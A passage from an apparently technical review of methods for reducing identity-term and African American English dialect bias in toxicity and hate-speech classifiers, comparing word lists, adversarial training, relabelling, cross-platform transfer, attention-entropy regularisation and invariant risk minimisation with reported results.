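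Zhou and colleagues didn't report how the word-list versions performed on dialect, so the largest comparison of these methods doesn't show whether their effect transfers to it. They also left out a version that used identity terms alone, because a classifier that saw only those terms was 63% accurate. Always guessing "non-toxic" would do equally well, since 54,000 of the 86,000 tweets are non-toxic. Identity terms appeared in only 4.4% of the training tweets and barely predicted the label. The Founta data is therefore poorly suited to testing a fix for identity-term bias, though it is good for studying dialect.

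Dialect-based debiasing lowered the false positive rate on African American English by less than one percentage point. It also took 0.3 points off the gap between the shares of Black and white authors' tweets that were flagged, less than discarding a random two-thirds of the training data did. Training only on hard tweets lowered the false positive rate on African American English more, from 16.8% to 13.7%, but left the racial gap unchanged, because the share of tweets flagged fell by about 0.9 points for both groups.

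Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the tests on the Davidson data. Debiasing on the word list raised the false positive rate from 25.0% to 28.6% for harmless identity terms, and from 63.6% to 72.7% for swear words. Dialect-based debiasing reduced the rate for African American English from 24.8% to 22.9%. If these are single runs, the percentages fit changes of only one or two tweets each, which is too few to show whether either method helps or harms.

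### Debiasing on words and measuring dialect

Chuang and colleagues filled part of the gap using the same tweets and word list, but with the smaller RoBERTa-base and a different method. It hides most of each tweet from the classifier. A generator network chooses which words to keep, roughly a fifth of them, and two other networks predict the label from those words. One of the two also receives the tweet's group: harmless identity term, possibly offensive identity term, swear word or none of these. The generator pays a penalty of

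10 · max(0, Lᵢ − Lₑ)

where Lₑ is the loss of the network that knows the group and Lᵢ the loss of the one that doesn't. With losses of 0.30 and 0.35, for example, the penalty is 0.5. The generator can reduce it by hiding words whose connection with toxicity changes from group to group. In a second version, the groups are dialects.

| Method | F1, all tweets | False positives, harmless identity terms | False positives, African American English |
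|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 91.7 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Deleting the listed words | 90.9 | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| Debiasing with word-list groups | 91.0 | 3.4 | 19.6 |
| Debiasing with dialect groups | 91.0 | 3.4 | 14.0 |

Debiasing with the word list cut false alarms on harmless identity terms by more than half, but raised the false alarm rate for African American English by 2.7 points. That rise is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, though there were only three runs. Chuang and colleagues don't comment on it. A plausible reason is that hiding the listed words makes the classifier rely more on other features that predict a toxic label, including those of the dialect. Deleting the words had a similar effect.

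The list also contains slurs and swear words, so this still doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing on identity terms. No published study appears to have debiased on identity terms alone and then measured dialect bias.

Debiasing on dialect helped with both problems. It reduced false alarms on harmless identity terms to 3.4%, the same rate as debiasing on the word list. Perhaps hiding most of a tweet reduces these errors whichever groups the method uses. Running the method with arbitrary groups would test this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

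### Training the dialect out

Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, the approach that Schäfer and colleagues later applied to groups. Here the adversary tries to tell from a tweet's vector whether the tweet is in African American English. Training alternates between improving the adversary and updating the toxicity classifier and the encoder, which produces the vectors, to minimise

α · L(toxicity prediction, label) + (1 − α) · L(dialect prediction, 0.5)

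The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in the dialect, which is no better than guessing. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05. They measured false positives on labelled test tweets and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, and assumed that all 20,000 were harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets in African American English | Without adversary | With adversary |
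|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta, flagged as abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett, flagged as abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Davidson, flagged as offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett, flagged as offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped with one training set but not the other. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the Davidson test set to its labels, since 97% of the tweets in African American English were marked toxic, which left only 49 that could show an improvement. That doesn't explain the lack of improvement on the Blodgett tweets. More likely, a classifier can't learn to recognize harmless African American English from data with almost no examples labelled harmless.

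Even on the Founta data, the adversary's accuracy fell by only a few points before toxicity detection began to collapse, so the encoder could not discard dialect completely and still detect toxicity. The paper also gives no false positive rates for other tweets, so some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer tweets overall, as with the hard tweets in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

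Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, reported results for both dialects when they tried the method on RoBERTa. With the usual mix of labels, the false positive rate for "abusive" fell only from 8.9% to 8.7% in African American English, and from 4.5% to 3.8% in white-aligned English. They then removed white-aligned tweets until both dialects had the same mix of labels. Balancing alone didn't close the gap, with rates of 10.7% for African American English and 4.9% for white-aligned English. Adding the adversary reduced the rate for African American English to 8.6%, but false positives for "hateful" rose from 1.5% to 4.4%.

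List-based methods can also target the dialect directly. Jin and colleagues penalised the importance a classifier gave to words common in African American English. On the Davidson data, the classifier then left 76.6% of ordinary tweets in the dialect unflagged, slightly worse than the 78.8% without the penalty. Setting the vectors of those words to zero before training reduced the share to 62.4%.

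Halevy and colleagues tested explanation regularisation too, to make BERT consider the context of in-group identifiers and phrases like "his ass". They also tried MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores for the two dialects. They conclude that racial bias persisted with both methods. Their own system uses a dialect detector and sends any flagged tweet it classifies as African American English to a second classifier, first trained on unlabelled tweets by African American authors and then only on labelled tweets in the dialect. They report substantially less bias with little loss of accuracy, but the system needs the dialect detector every time it runs.

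### Changing the labels

Relabelling gave Zhou and colleagues their best result on both dialect and race. They assumed that a tweet deserves the same label as its translation into white-aligned English. They prompted GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with four example pairs to translate the African American English training tweets labelled toxic. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets (12%).

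False positives on African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the gap in flagging rates between Black and white authors narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 points. F1 fell by less than a point. This loss is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same bias, so some correct predictions may be counted as errors.

These corrections call for caution. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 changes were mistakes. The classifiers that judged the translations were trained on the biased labels. GPT-3 removed swearing along with the dialect, turning "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", so some of the corrections concern profanity more than grammar.

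The experiment also lacks a control. All the relabelled tweets went from toxic to non-toxic, and the detector had classified all of them as being in the dialect. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen tweets of this kind would presumably also reduce flagging, though less accurately. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right tweets.

The racial gap is also based on small numbers. African Americans made up about 9% of the survey's participants. If they wrote the same share of the 12,000 tweets, the drop in their flagging rate from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets.

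Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and strongly advise against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of African American English and could add toxicity of its own. They recommend human translations, and annotators who speak the dialect or have studied it.

### Finding the dialect

All these results depend on the detector, which studies use differently. Xia and colleagues counted a tweet as African American English if the detector gave that at least an 80% probability. Halevy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 60% to get more tweets, and Zhou and colleagues assigned each tweet its most probable dialect. Halevy and colleagues found 1,265 tweets in the dialect in the Founta data, including both toxic and harmless ones, while Zhou and colleagues had 8,260 toxic ones in their training data alone. The false positive rates in these two studies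 therefore describe very different sets of tweets.

The looser definition includes some doubtful cases. For example, Zhou and colleagues present the tweet "oh fucking hell take a day off man" as African American English, though it has no obvious feature of the dialect. The detector relies mainly on words, so it may assign some tweets to the dialect partly because they contain swearing. If so, debiasing on the detector's output would partly amount to debiasing on swear words.

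The detector also doesn't reliably identify an author's race. Among tweets by people who had reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the detector's probability that a tweet was in the dialect and its author being African American. Many African Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet, or at all, and other people sometimes do. The measured disparity depends on whether tweets are grouped by detected dialect or by reported race. The network trained on the Davidson data gave tweets in the detected dialect an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. When tweets were grouped by reported race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

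The 2022 survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* recommends dialect labels from human annotators over automatic ones. The survey also notes that most research on racial bias in toxicity detection focuses on African American English. It is therefore even less clear whether debiasing on identity terms helps or harms speakers of other dialects.

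## Do the gains survive a move to another dataset or platform?

Debiasing often still helps on another platform, but how much it helps depends on how the new platform reuses the earlier work. A small forum might download a finished classifier and run it on its own comments. A company with some labelled comments might fine-tune someone else's debiased model, which means continuing its training on those comments. A larger company might borrow only the method and debias a new classifier from scratch. Researchers tend to call success at any of these "transfer" or "generalisation", but a method can succeed at one and fail at another.

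### Why platforms differ

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared hate speech on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They scored each token by its association with the hateful label, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(t, hateful) = log [ P(t, hateful) / (P(t) · P(hateful)) ]

If 7% of all posts are hateful but 28% of the posts containing "jews" are, that token's PMI is log 4. A token unrelated to hate has a PMI of zero. The last column of the table lists the harmless identity terms among each platform's ten highest-scoring tokens.

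| Platform | How researchers collected the posts | Share hateful | Harmless identity terms in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | From selected communities | 7.8% | gay, women |
| Twitter | Random sample, boosted with likely abuse | 5.3% | none |
| Gab | Random sample | 6.7% | white, whites, jew, jews, muslim, islam, women |
| Stormfront | Random sample | 11.4% | white, whites, black, blacks, jew, jews |

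People on these platforms attack different groups, so a classifier learns different shortcuts from each platform's data. A debiasing list made from the top-ranked Twitter terms would miss the terms that matter most on Gab.

The way researchers collect posts can also add shortcuts. In an older collection of tweets, "football" and "announcer" predicted hate speech because of how the collectors had chosen the tweets. Ramponi and Tonelli therefore avoided datasets built by searching for keywords or following particular users.

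The datasets also define hateful posts differently. The Gab dataset's definition covers attacks on human dignity and calls for violence, and some of the posts it labels hateful target political groups. Ramponi and Tonelli relabeled those posts as non-hateful to match the other datasets. Without that change, a classifier trained on Gab would get false positives on Reddit for posts that are hateful under the Gab definition.

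Finally, the share of toxic comments differs between platforms, both overall and for each group, so a correction that is right for one platform can easily be too strong or too weak for another. On Wikipedia, instance weighting gave a harmless comment containing "gay" a weight of 2.12. In Borkan and colleagues' forum comments, where 28% of comments about homosexuality and 8% of all comments were toxic, the weight would be only 0.92/0.72 = 1.28. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is based on a word and the second on any reference to the group.

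### Running a finished classifier elsewhere

Ramponi and Tonelli built a list by averaging each token's score over the four platforms and taking the top 200. Two annotators sorted these by hand and identified 40 harmless identity terms, including "muslims", "lesbian" and "refugees". Before training BERT, the researchers replaced every listed term with one special token, a method they call masking. Unlike Garg and colleagues' blindness, masking applies only during training. The finished classifier therefore receives the word "jews" unchanged in a new post, but it has never learned to associate that word with the hateful label.

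A classifier was trained on each platform and run on all four. The table shows false positive rates for non-hateful posts that contain a listed term, first without debiasing and then with masking. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Gab | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3 → 7.5 | 9.6 → 8.3 | 19.8 → 10.1 | 16.4 → 6.6 |
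| Twitter | 29.9 → 12.6 | 11.0 → 5.4 | 41.7 → 24.1 | 40.2 → 11.6 |
| Gab | 29.2 → 15.0 | 10.0 → 3.2 | 31.4 → 13.6 | 37.7 → 13.0 |
| Stormfront | 17.9 → 14.4 | 5.6 → 4.3 | 25.6 → 18.3 | 15.7 → 9.9 |

Masking reduced false alarms in all twelve moves to another platform, cutting the average rate from 23.6% to 11.8%. That is a slightly larger proportional reduction than on the training platform, where the rate fell from 17.4% to 9.1%. A few of the smaller reductions, such as the one for the move from Reddit to Twitter, could be chance, but most are far larger than the variation between runs. This is the best evidence that the benefit of debiasing with a list can carry over to another platform.

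The error rate itself is much less stable. With masking, the Twitter classifier wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless Twitter posts with identity terms, down from 11.0% without masking. On Gab, it still wrongly flagged 24.1% of such posts with masking. Someone who installed it on a site like Gab and expected the Twitter rate would get more than four times as many false alarms on these posts.

Masking also made the classifiers somewhat less accurate. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, fell from 64.0 to 62.0 on other platforms. Around nine in ten posts are non-hateful and easy to classify, so most of the loss is probably in the F1 score for hateful posts, which would have fallen by almost 4 points. The largest drop in macro F1, from 69.6 to 63.5, came when the Reddit classifier was tested on Stormfront, where much of the hate concerns race. The paper doesn't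 report how many hateful posts about listed groups the classifiers missed, so false alarms may have fallen partly because the classifiers flagged fewer posts about those groups, hateful or not.

The list also drew on labelled posts from all four platforms, including the one on which each classifier was tested. A real developer might not have labelled posts from a new platform. The same list determined which test posts counted, so the experiment shows that a fix for "muslim" learned on Twitter still works for "muslim" on Gab, but not what happens to words that matter on a new platform and aren't on the list.

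Other ways of editing the training data worked less well than masking the listed terms. Deleting the terms reduced the average false positive rate on other platforms only to 17.2%, and false positives rose in two of the three moves from Stormfront. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that deletion shifts a term's association with hate onto the surrounding words, while masking leaves a token in place to carry it. They also masked words that predict hate without naming a group, such as "people", "country" and "streets", to try to make the classifiers less dependent on the platform they were trained on. This changed the results very little, with a false positive rate of 23.2% and a macro F1 of 63.9.

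Training only on the most ambiguous third of the posts raised the average rate on other platforms to 26.0%. Even on Twitter, the rate rose from 11.0% to 14.7%. When Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of filter on the same collection of tweets, false alarms on harmless identity terms fell. However, they counted both abusive and hateful tweets as toxic, while Ramponi and Tonelli counted only hateful ones and removed about 10,900 duplicates. These two differences may have been enough to reverse the result.

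### Fine-tuning a debiased model on new data

Jin and colleagues tested whether debiasing a model once still reduces bias after other teams fine-tune it without debiasing it again. They trained RoBERTa on a source dataset with explanation regularisation, using Kennedy and colleagues' 25 terms. They then replaced the final classification layer and trained the whole model on a target dataset with the ordinary loss.

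Training on a second dataset can change a model's bias by itself. Isolating the effect of debiasing therefore requires a comparison with ordinary transfer, which uses the same two datasets in the same order but no debiasing.

The table shows the results for Gab and Stormfront in both directions. Template bias is the sum of the differences in false positive rates on the template sentences, so lower is better. Its scale may not match the totals from other papers. The news column gives the share of harmless *New York Times* sentences with listed terms that the classifier left unflagged. Figures after ± are standard deviations over six runs.

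| Training | Template bias | News sentences not flagged | F1 on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab only | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 72.1% ± 7.3 | 49.6 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 66.7% ± 10.6 | 47.8 |
| Stormfront with debiasing, then Gab | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 75.3% ± 4.8 | 49.9 |
| Gab with debiasing | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 81.2% ± 11 | 43.4 |
| Stormfront only | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 73.1% ± 10 | 53.7 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 77.0% ± 1.1 | 55.8 |
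| Gab with debiasing, then Stormfront | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 81.2% ± 1.1 | 56.4 |
| Stormfront with debiasing | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 83.7% ± 8.0 | 51.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of debiasing "are indeed transferable", though they note that debiasing directly on the target works better. Their debiased models beat the models trained only on the target, but on the template sentences, most of that improvement came from ordinary transfer. It accounts for 6.0 of the 7.8 points by which template bias fell for Gab, and about 3.3 of the 4.7 points for Stormfront. Perhaps the second dataset gave the model more examples of identity terms in harmless posts.

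The remaining effect of debiasing is small. It is 1.8 points on Gab and 1.4 on Stormfront, with standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.1, so either difference could easily be chance. Debiasing directly on the target dataset lowered template bias by 15.8 points on Gab and 7.7 on Stormfront.

The method does better on the news sentences. After fine-tuning on Gab, transfer from the debiased source left 8.6 points more of them unflagged than ordinary transfer did, though the standard error is almost 5 points. After fine-tuning on Stormfront, the difference was 4.2 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which is hard to attribute to chance. So some of the debiasing probably survives, but much less than a comparison with the target-only models suggests.

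Starting from a debiased model has the clear advantage of not reducing accuracy. Direct debiasing lowered F1 by about 6 points on Gab and 2 on Stormfront, while models that started from a debiased source did at least as well as those trained only on the target.

Jin and colleagues also split single datasets in half, debiased a model on one half and fine-tuned it on the other. For Gab, template bias was 21.5 after training on the second half alone, 17.7 after ordinary transfer and 10.0 after transfer from a debiased model. Debiasing reduced bias by 7.7 points, compared with 1.8 when the source was Stormfront. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't always erase the effect, and a debiased model may even be less likely to relearn the importance of listed terms. The result for the Stormfront halves is less clear, because template bias fell from 11.6 with ordinary transfer to 7.5 with debiased transfer,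 but the share of news sentences left unflagged also fell, from 74.1% to 69.5%.

One way to try to preserve the debiasing is to freeze the debiased model and train only the new final layer. This worked when moving from Stormfront to Gab, where template bias fell to 7.8, although F1 dropped to 45.4. When moving from Gab to Stormfront, freezing raised template bias from 6.9 to 8.2 and cut the share of unflagged news sentences from 81.2% to 64.6%. Jin and colleagues suspect that a frozen model is less flexible and so pushes the classifier towards simple shortcuts.

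Developers who can debias on their own data gain little from starting with an already debiased model. Compared with direct debiasing alone, doing both lowered template bias from 4.2 to 3.4 on Gab but raised it from 3.8 to 4.5 on Stormfront.

### Dialect, and several biases at once

For dialect, Jin and colleagues debiased a classifier on the Founta tweets and then fine-tuned it on the Davidson tweets. Like Xia and colleagues, they tested the result on 20,000 tweets in African American English that they assumed were harmless; of those they checked by hand, 93% were clearly non-toxic. The classifier trained only on the Davidson data left 78.8% of the tweets unflagged, and ordinary transfer left 79.0%. Debiasing the source classifier before transfer raised the share to 80.3% with a penalty on dialect words and to 81.2% with an adversary that removed dialect information. Debiasing directly on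 the Davidson data had made the results slightly worse, so transfer seems to succeed here where the direct method fails.

Two other results make that reading doubtful. When Jin and colleagues trained on Founta together with either Gab or Stormfront, without debiasing, the final classifier left 81.0% or 81.1% of the tweets unflagged. Adding a second dataset therefore helped as much as adversarial debiasing did. And when they split the Founta data in half, debiasing on the first half didn't help on the second. The adversarial version left 71.1% of the tweets unflagged, compared with 73.6% for a classifier trained only on the second half.

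The joint training was meant to produce one model that reduces several biases for anyone who fine-tunes it. The table shows two combinations of sources. The template bias and news results come from fine-tuning on the hate speech dataset that wasn't a source, and the dialect results come from fine-tuning the same source model on Davidson.

| Sources, then hate speech target | Debiasing on the sources | Template bias | News sentences not flagged | Dialect tweets not flagged |
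|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab and Founta, then Stormfront | None | 11.0 | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Gab and Founta, then Stormfront | Penalty for both biases | 8.4 | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Gab and Founta, then Stormfront | Penalty for groups, adversary for dialect | 8.9 | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| Stormfront and Founta, then Gab | None | 12.4 | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| Stormfront and Founta, then Gab | Penalty for both biases | 12.3 | 68.4% | 80.1% |
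| Stormfront and Founta, then Gab | Penalty for groups, adversary for dialect | 21.3 | 65.8% | 81.1% |

With Gab and Founta as the source datasets, debiasing reduced identity-term bias on Stormfront but lowered F1 by about 3 points. With Stormfront and Founta as the sources, it did not reduce this bias on Gab, and the version with the adversary did no better than a classifier trained on Gab alone, which had a template bias of 20.0. Dialect results hardly changed in either case.

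Jin and colleagues don't explain the failure. The difference in dataset size may have contributed, since Gab supplied almost 23,000 training posts and Stormfront fewer than 8,000, compared with 41,000 Founta tweets. A small source could have little influence on a model that learns mostly from a larger one.

Jin and colleagues also tried three sources, adding short biographies to address gender stereotypes about occupations. After fine-tuning on Stormfront, template bias was 10.0 or 13.2 depending on the version, compared with 12.2 for the same sources without debiasing. They say the benefits aren't automatic and advise developers to measure bias again after fine-tuning.

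### Repeating a method on a second dataset

Debiasing a new classifier from scratch avoids losing the benefit during fine-tuning, but the method still has to work on the new data. Explanation regularisation cut template bias by 79% on Gab and 67% on Stormfront. Other methods have been less reliable. Xia and colleagues' adversary reduced dialect bias on the Founta data but not on the Davidson data. Augmentation helped held-out terms much more in Zeng and colleagues' replication than in the original experiment.

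The broadest recent comparison is *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, which tested six debiasing methods on BERT and RoBERTa with samples from Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each method had twelve cases per dataset, one for each combination of four models and three kinds of bias (race, gender and religion). The main measure was close to the counterfactual gap. Identity swaps reduced it in every case, but the other methods were inconsistent. Balancing the share of toxic comments for each group, much as Dixon and colleagues did, helped in 58% of cases on Civil Comments and 75% on Jigsaw. A method that discourages the model from focusing on a few words helped in 17% of cases on Civil Comments and 50% on Jigsaw.

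Both datasets come from the same platform, so these are not differences between platforms. According to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification dataset*, the Jigsaw data consists of comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that shut down in 2017. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* describes the Civil Comments dataset as an exact replica of the data Jigsaw released, with comments from about 50 English-language news sites.

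The changes in ranking therefore probably reflect sampling and chance more than differences between online communities. The Jigsaw test sets are small, with only 200 comments for each religion. If the methods rank differently on two samples from the same platform, a ranking from one dataset is a poor guide to how they will rank on another platform.

Whether identity swaps succeed also depends on the measure. Swaps consistently reduced the counterfactual gap, but the difference in false positive rates between comments about Black people and comments about white people grew in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on Civil Comments, the counterfactual gap for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, while the difference in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points. But for religion, differences in false positive rates narrowed in seven of the eight combinations.

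The two measures can diverge because only the counterfactual gap compares comments that are identical except for the group named. The false positive rates compare the comments people wrote about each group, which may concern different topics. Suppose harmless comments about group A score 0.10 higher because they more often discuss crime, while naming group B adds 0.10 to a comment's score. The two effects cancel out, so the groups have similar rates. Training on swaps removes the effect of the name but leaves the effect of the topic, so group A ends up with a higher rate. This may be what happened with race, since the differences were small to begin with, but *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* doesn't test it.

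Penalties on the importance of identity terms can have the same side effect. One version in the comparison, applied to BERT on Civil Comments, widened the racial difference in false positive rates from 1.0 to between 3.3 and 3.7 points, even though the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength to balance accuracy against this difference. Overall, however, the penalties improved several other measures on both datasets, especially differences in missed toxicity.

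The same study includes a rare recent test of a short list. The researchers penalised only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") and then measured gender bias with a vocabulary of 222 words for each gender. They report that the shorter list made little difference to how well the penalty worked. This supports the earlier hint that debiasing can spread from "woman" to words like "girl" and "wife". But pronouns are among the most common gendered words, so many of the test comments probably contained a listed word. The test also didn't include any group missing from the list.

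The comparison also covered three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers prompted to judge comments without training them on the datasets. Adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about race, gender or religion reduced the counterfactual measure for every model and kind of bias on both datasets. It also narrowed the differences in false positive rates between religions in all six combinations of model and dataset. The difference for race fell from 11.0 to 1.9 points on Civil Comments for Llama 3.2, but only from 8.2 to 8.0 for Qwen3-8B, the largest model.

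## Do methods without a list, or language models used as moderators, do better?

The two methods described below achieved modest or uneven gains, although they use no list of identity terms and so should be better suited to groups that lists omit. Current language models recognise hate speech far better than the classifiers of 2018 to 2022, but some still treat groups unequally, and developers rarely disclose whether training involved a list.

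### Spreading a model's attention

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, which tested what happens without "woman" and "women" on the list, also proposes a method called EAR. The method is based on the idea that a classifier overfits to a word when it processes the word using little context from the rest of the sentence. EAR discourages this for every word, so nobody has to choose which words to list.

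BERT has twelve layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to the new vector, and the weights for one token add up to 1. In a toy example from the paper, the new vector for "Girl" comes almost entirely from "Girl", while the vector for "you" draws on the whole sentence.

Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. EAR first averages the weights over the heads, which gives a′ᵢⱼ, the weight that token i puts on token j. It then turns these averages into probabilities and computes their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

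aᵢⱼ = exp(a′ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a′ᵢₖ)

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

The entropy Hᵢ is highest when token i attends equally to every token. Averaging Hᵢ over the tokens gives one number for each layer, Hˡ, and the training loss becomes

L = L_C − α Σₗ Hˡ

where L_C is the ordinary classification loss and α sets the strength of the new term. Because of the minus sign, wider attention lowers the loss.

If one token in a four-token sentence puts a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.1 on each of the others, the first formula turns these into one weight of 0.38 and three of 0.21, with an entropy of 1.35. Even attention would give an entropy of 1.39, and attention only to itself would give 1.27. The range is narrow because the first formula flattens weights that already added up to 1, so α has to be large enough for such small differences to matter.

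Spreading attention evenly gives the classifier access to context but doesn't ensure that it uses that context well. The vector for "gay" can still raise the toxicity score when it includes information from the surrounding words. EAR also averages attention over the heads before computing entropy, so it can't distinguish a layer in which each head focuses on a different token from one in which every head attends to all tokens evenly.

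### Better rankings, but not fewer false alarms

Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on the same tweets and template sentences used to test the SOC penalty. Some of the tweets are English and Italian tweets about women, and the rest are English tweets that attack many kinds of people. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an estimate based on the paper's F1 scores.

| Training data | Method | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | F1 for hateful class, real tweets | Harmless templates flagged (estimate) |
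|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, misogyny | No debiasing | 71.0 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 56 |
| English, misogyny | EAR | 80.1 | 75.2 | 70.8 | 57 |
| Italian, misogyny | No debiasing | 47.3 | 47.5 | 83.6 | 88 |
| Italian, misogyny | EAR | 48.6 | 48.7 | 84.7 | 88 |
| English, many targets | No debiasing | 69.4 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 26 |
| English, many targets | EAR | 74.3 | 71.3 | 91.9 | 93 |

EAR's English misogyny result is the best of the three. Subgroup AUC rose by 9 points and improved for each of the twelve terms for women, although EAR was not given any of them. EAR also kept its accuracy on real tweets, where the SOC penalty with its full list had lowered F1 by about 10 points.

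In Italian, EAR gained only 1.3 points. Attanasio and colleagues write that EAR "generalizes better to different languages and contexts" than similar methods because it doesn't depend on a list. Their experiment shows that developers can apply EAR in Italian without translating anything, but no model in the Italian test did better than guessing on the templates, so the results don't show that EAR removes bias there.

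The false positive rates estimated in the last column are less favourable to EAR than the AUCs. They are calculated from the paper's F1 for the hateful class and its average F1 over both classes, which together determine a single classifier's false positive rate because half the template sentences are hateful. The estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over ten runs. They suggest that in English misogyny detection, the false positive rate on the templates hardly changed, and that the AUC rose mainly because the classifier recognised more of the hateful sentences.

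On the tweets with many targets, EAR seems to have made false positives much more common. The published scores imply that the average false positive rate was at most 56% without EAR and at least 81% with it, regardless of how the ten runs varied. AUC can rise at the same time because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the training data, 88% of the tweets were labelled "hateful", and the classifier trained with EAR apparently gave nearly every sentence a high score. Its F1 on real tweets was 91.9, but a classifier that called every tweet hateful would score about 94.

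A site could fix this by raising its threshold, and the better ordering would then be useful. But it would need its own labelled comments to choose the threshold, and a small forum often has none.

Attention entropy can also produce a list of words that a classifier overfits. Attanasio and colleagues used it to find Italian words such as "bella". For the tweets with many targets, the top ten words were mostly slurs but also included "shut" and "okay". For English misogyny, "girls" was the only neutral name for a group. The researchers kept only words that appear in more than 1% of the tweets, which rules out the names of most small groups. They warn against treating the ranking as complete.

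In the 2025 comparison, an attention regularisation method that uses no list reduced bias in only 17% of cases on Civil Comments and 50% on Jigsaw. Attention regularisation therefore helps on some data, but dropping the list doesn't make the benefit more reliable.

### Looking for what holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to keep a classifier from learning shortcuts by penalising features whose relation to the label changes between environments, such as different forums. It needs training data divided into those environments. If "gay" predicts toxicity strongly on one forum and weakly on another, while an insult predicts it equally well on both, a classifier trained with IRM should rely on the insult.

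Let Φ(x) be the classifier's raw score and Rᵉ its average loss in environment e. IRM multiplies the score by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (∂Rᵉ(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether more extreme or less extreme scores would suit an environment better. It is zero in every environment only if the same scores suit all of them.

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a comment mentions a certain group. In one environment, 80% of comments are either toxic with a mention or harmless without one. In another, 90% are. Ordinary training on both gives the classifier 85% confidence in this pattern, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The derivatives in IRM's penalty are about +0.087 and −0.087. With λ = 100, the penalty is 1.5, which raises the total loss from 0.85 to 2.35. If the classifier instead ignores the mention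 and gives every comment a 50% chance of being toxic, the loss is only 1.39 and there is no penalty, so IRM drops the feature.

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested this in 2020 on Civil Comments, with the same 80% and 90% rates. They built the environments by choosing which comments to include. In a third environment, kept for testing, they reversed the pattern so it held for only 10% of comments. Half the comments in each environment were toxic, and half mentioned the group. They used a linear classifier that received each comment as a ready-made sentence vector.

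The table gives results in the reversed environment, averaged over ten runs. The error gap is the average of two differences between comments that mention the group and those that don't, one in the false positive rate and the other in the share of toxic comments missed.

| Group | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRM | Error gap, ordinary training | Error gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
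| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM narrowed the gap considerably for three of the four groups. Its accuracy was still much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a classifier that does not use the shortcut. On data like the training data, IRM lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

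These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tried 50 random settings for each kind of training and chose the best partly by its accuracy in the reversed environment, which a developer would not have. They acknowledge this and say they followed earlier work on IRM to make the comparison fair.

Adragna and colleagues also tested what IRM had learned to use instead of the group. They represented each comment in two ways, as the sum of its word vectors and as their average. Only the sum contains information about length. IRM reached 62.3% in the reversed environment with sums, but exactly 50% with averages. They conclude that IRM was probably using comment length, which predicts toxicity in this dataset but doesn't cause it. They expect the classifier to do worse on Twitter, where all posts are short.

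Length may not be the whole explanation. In this test, the classifiers also received a marker showing whether the comment mentioned the group. With averaged vectors, ordinary training was right 85.1% of the time on data like the training data and 12.0% in the reversed environment. A classifier that used only the marker would get 85% and 10%, so the words had almost no influence, even though an average still contains information about insults. Perhaps the averaged vectors were too small to have much effect alongside the marker. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that IRM learned to recognise abuse.

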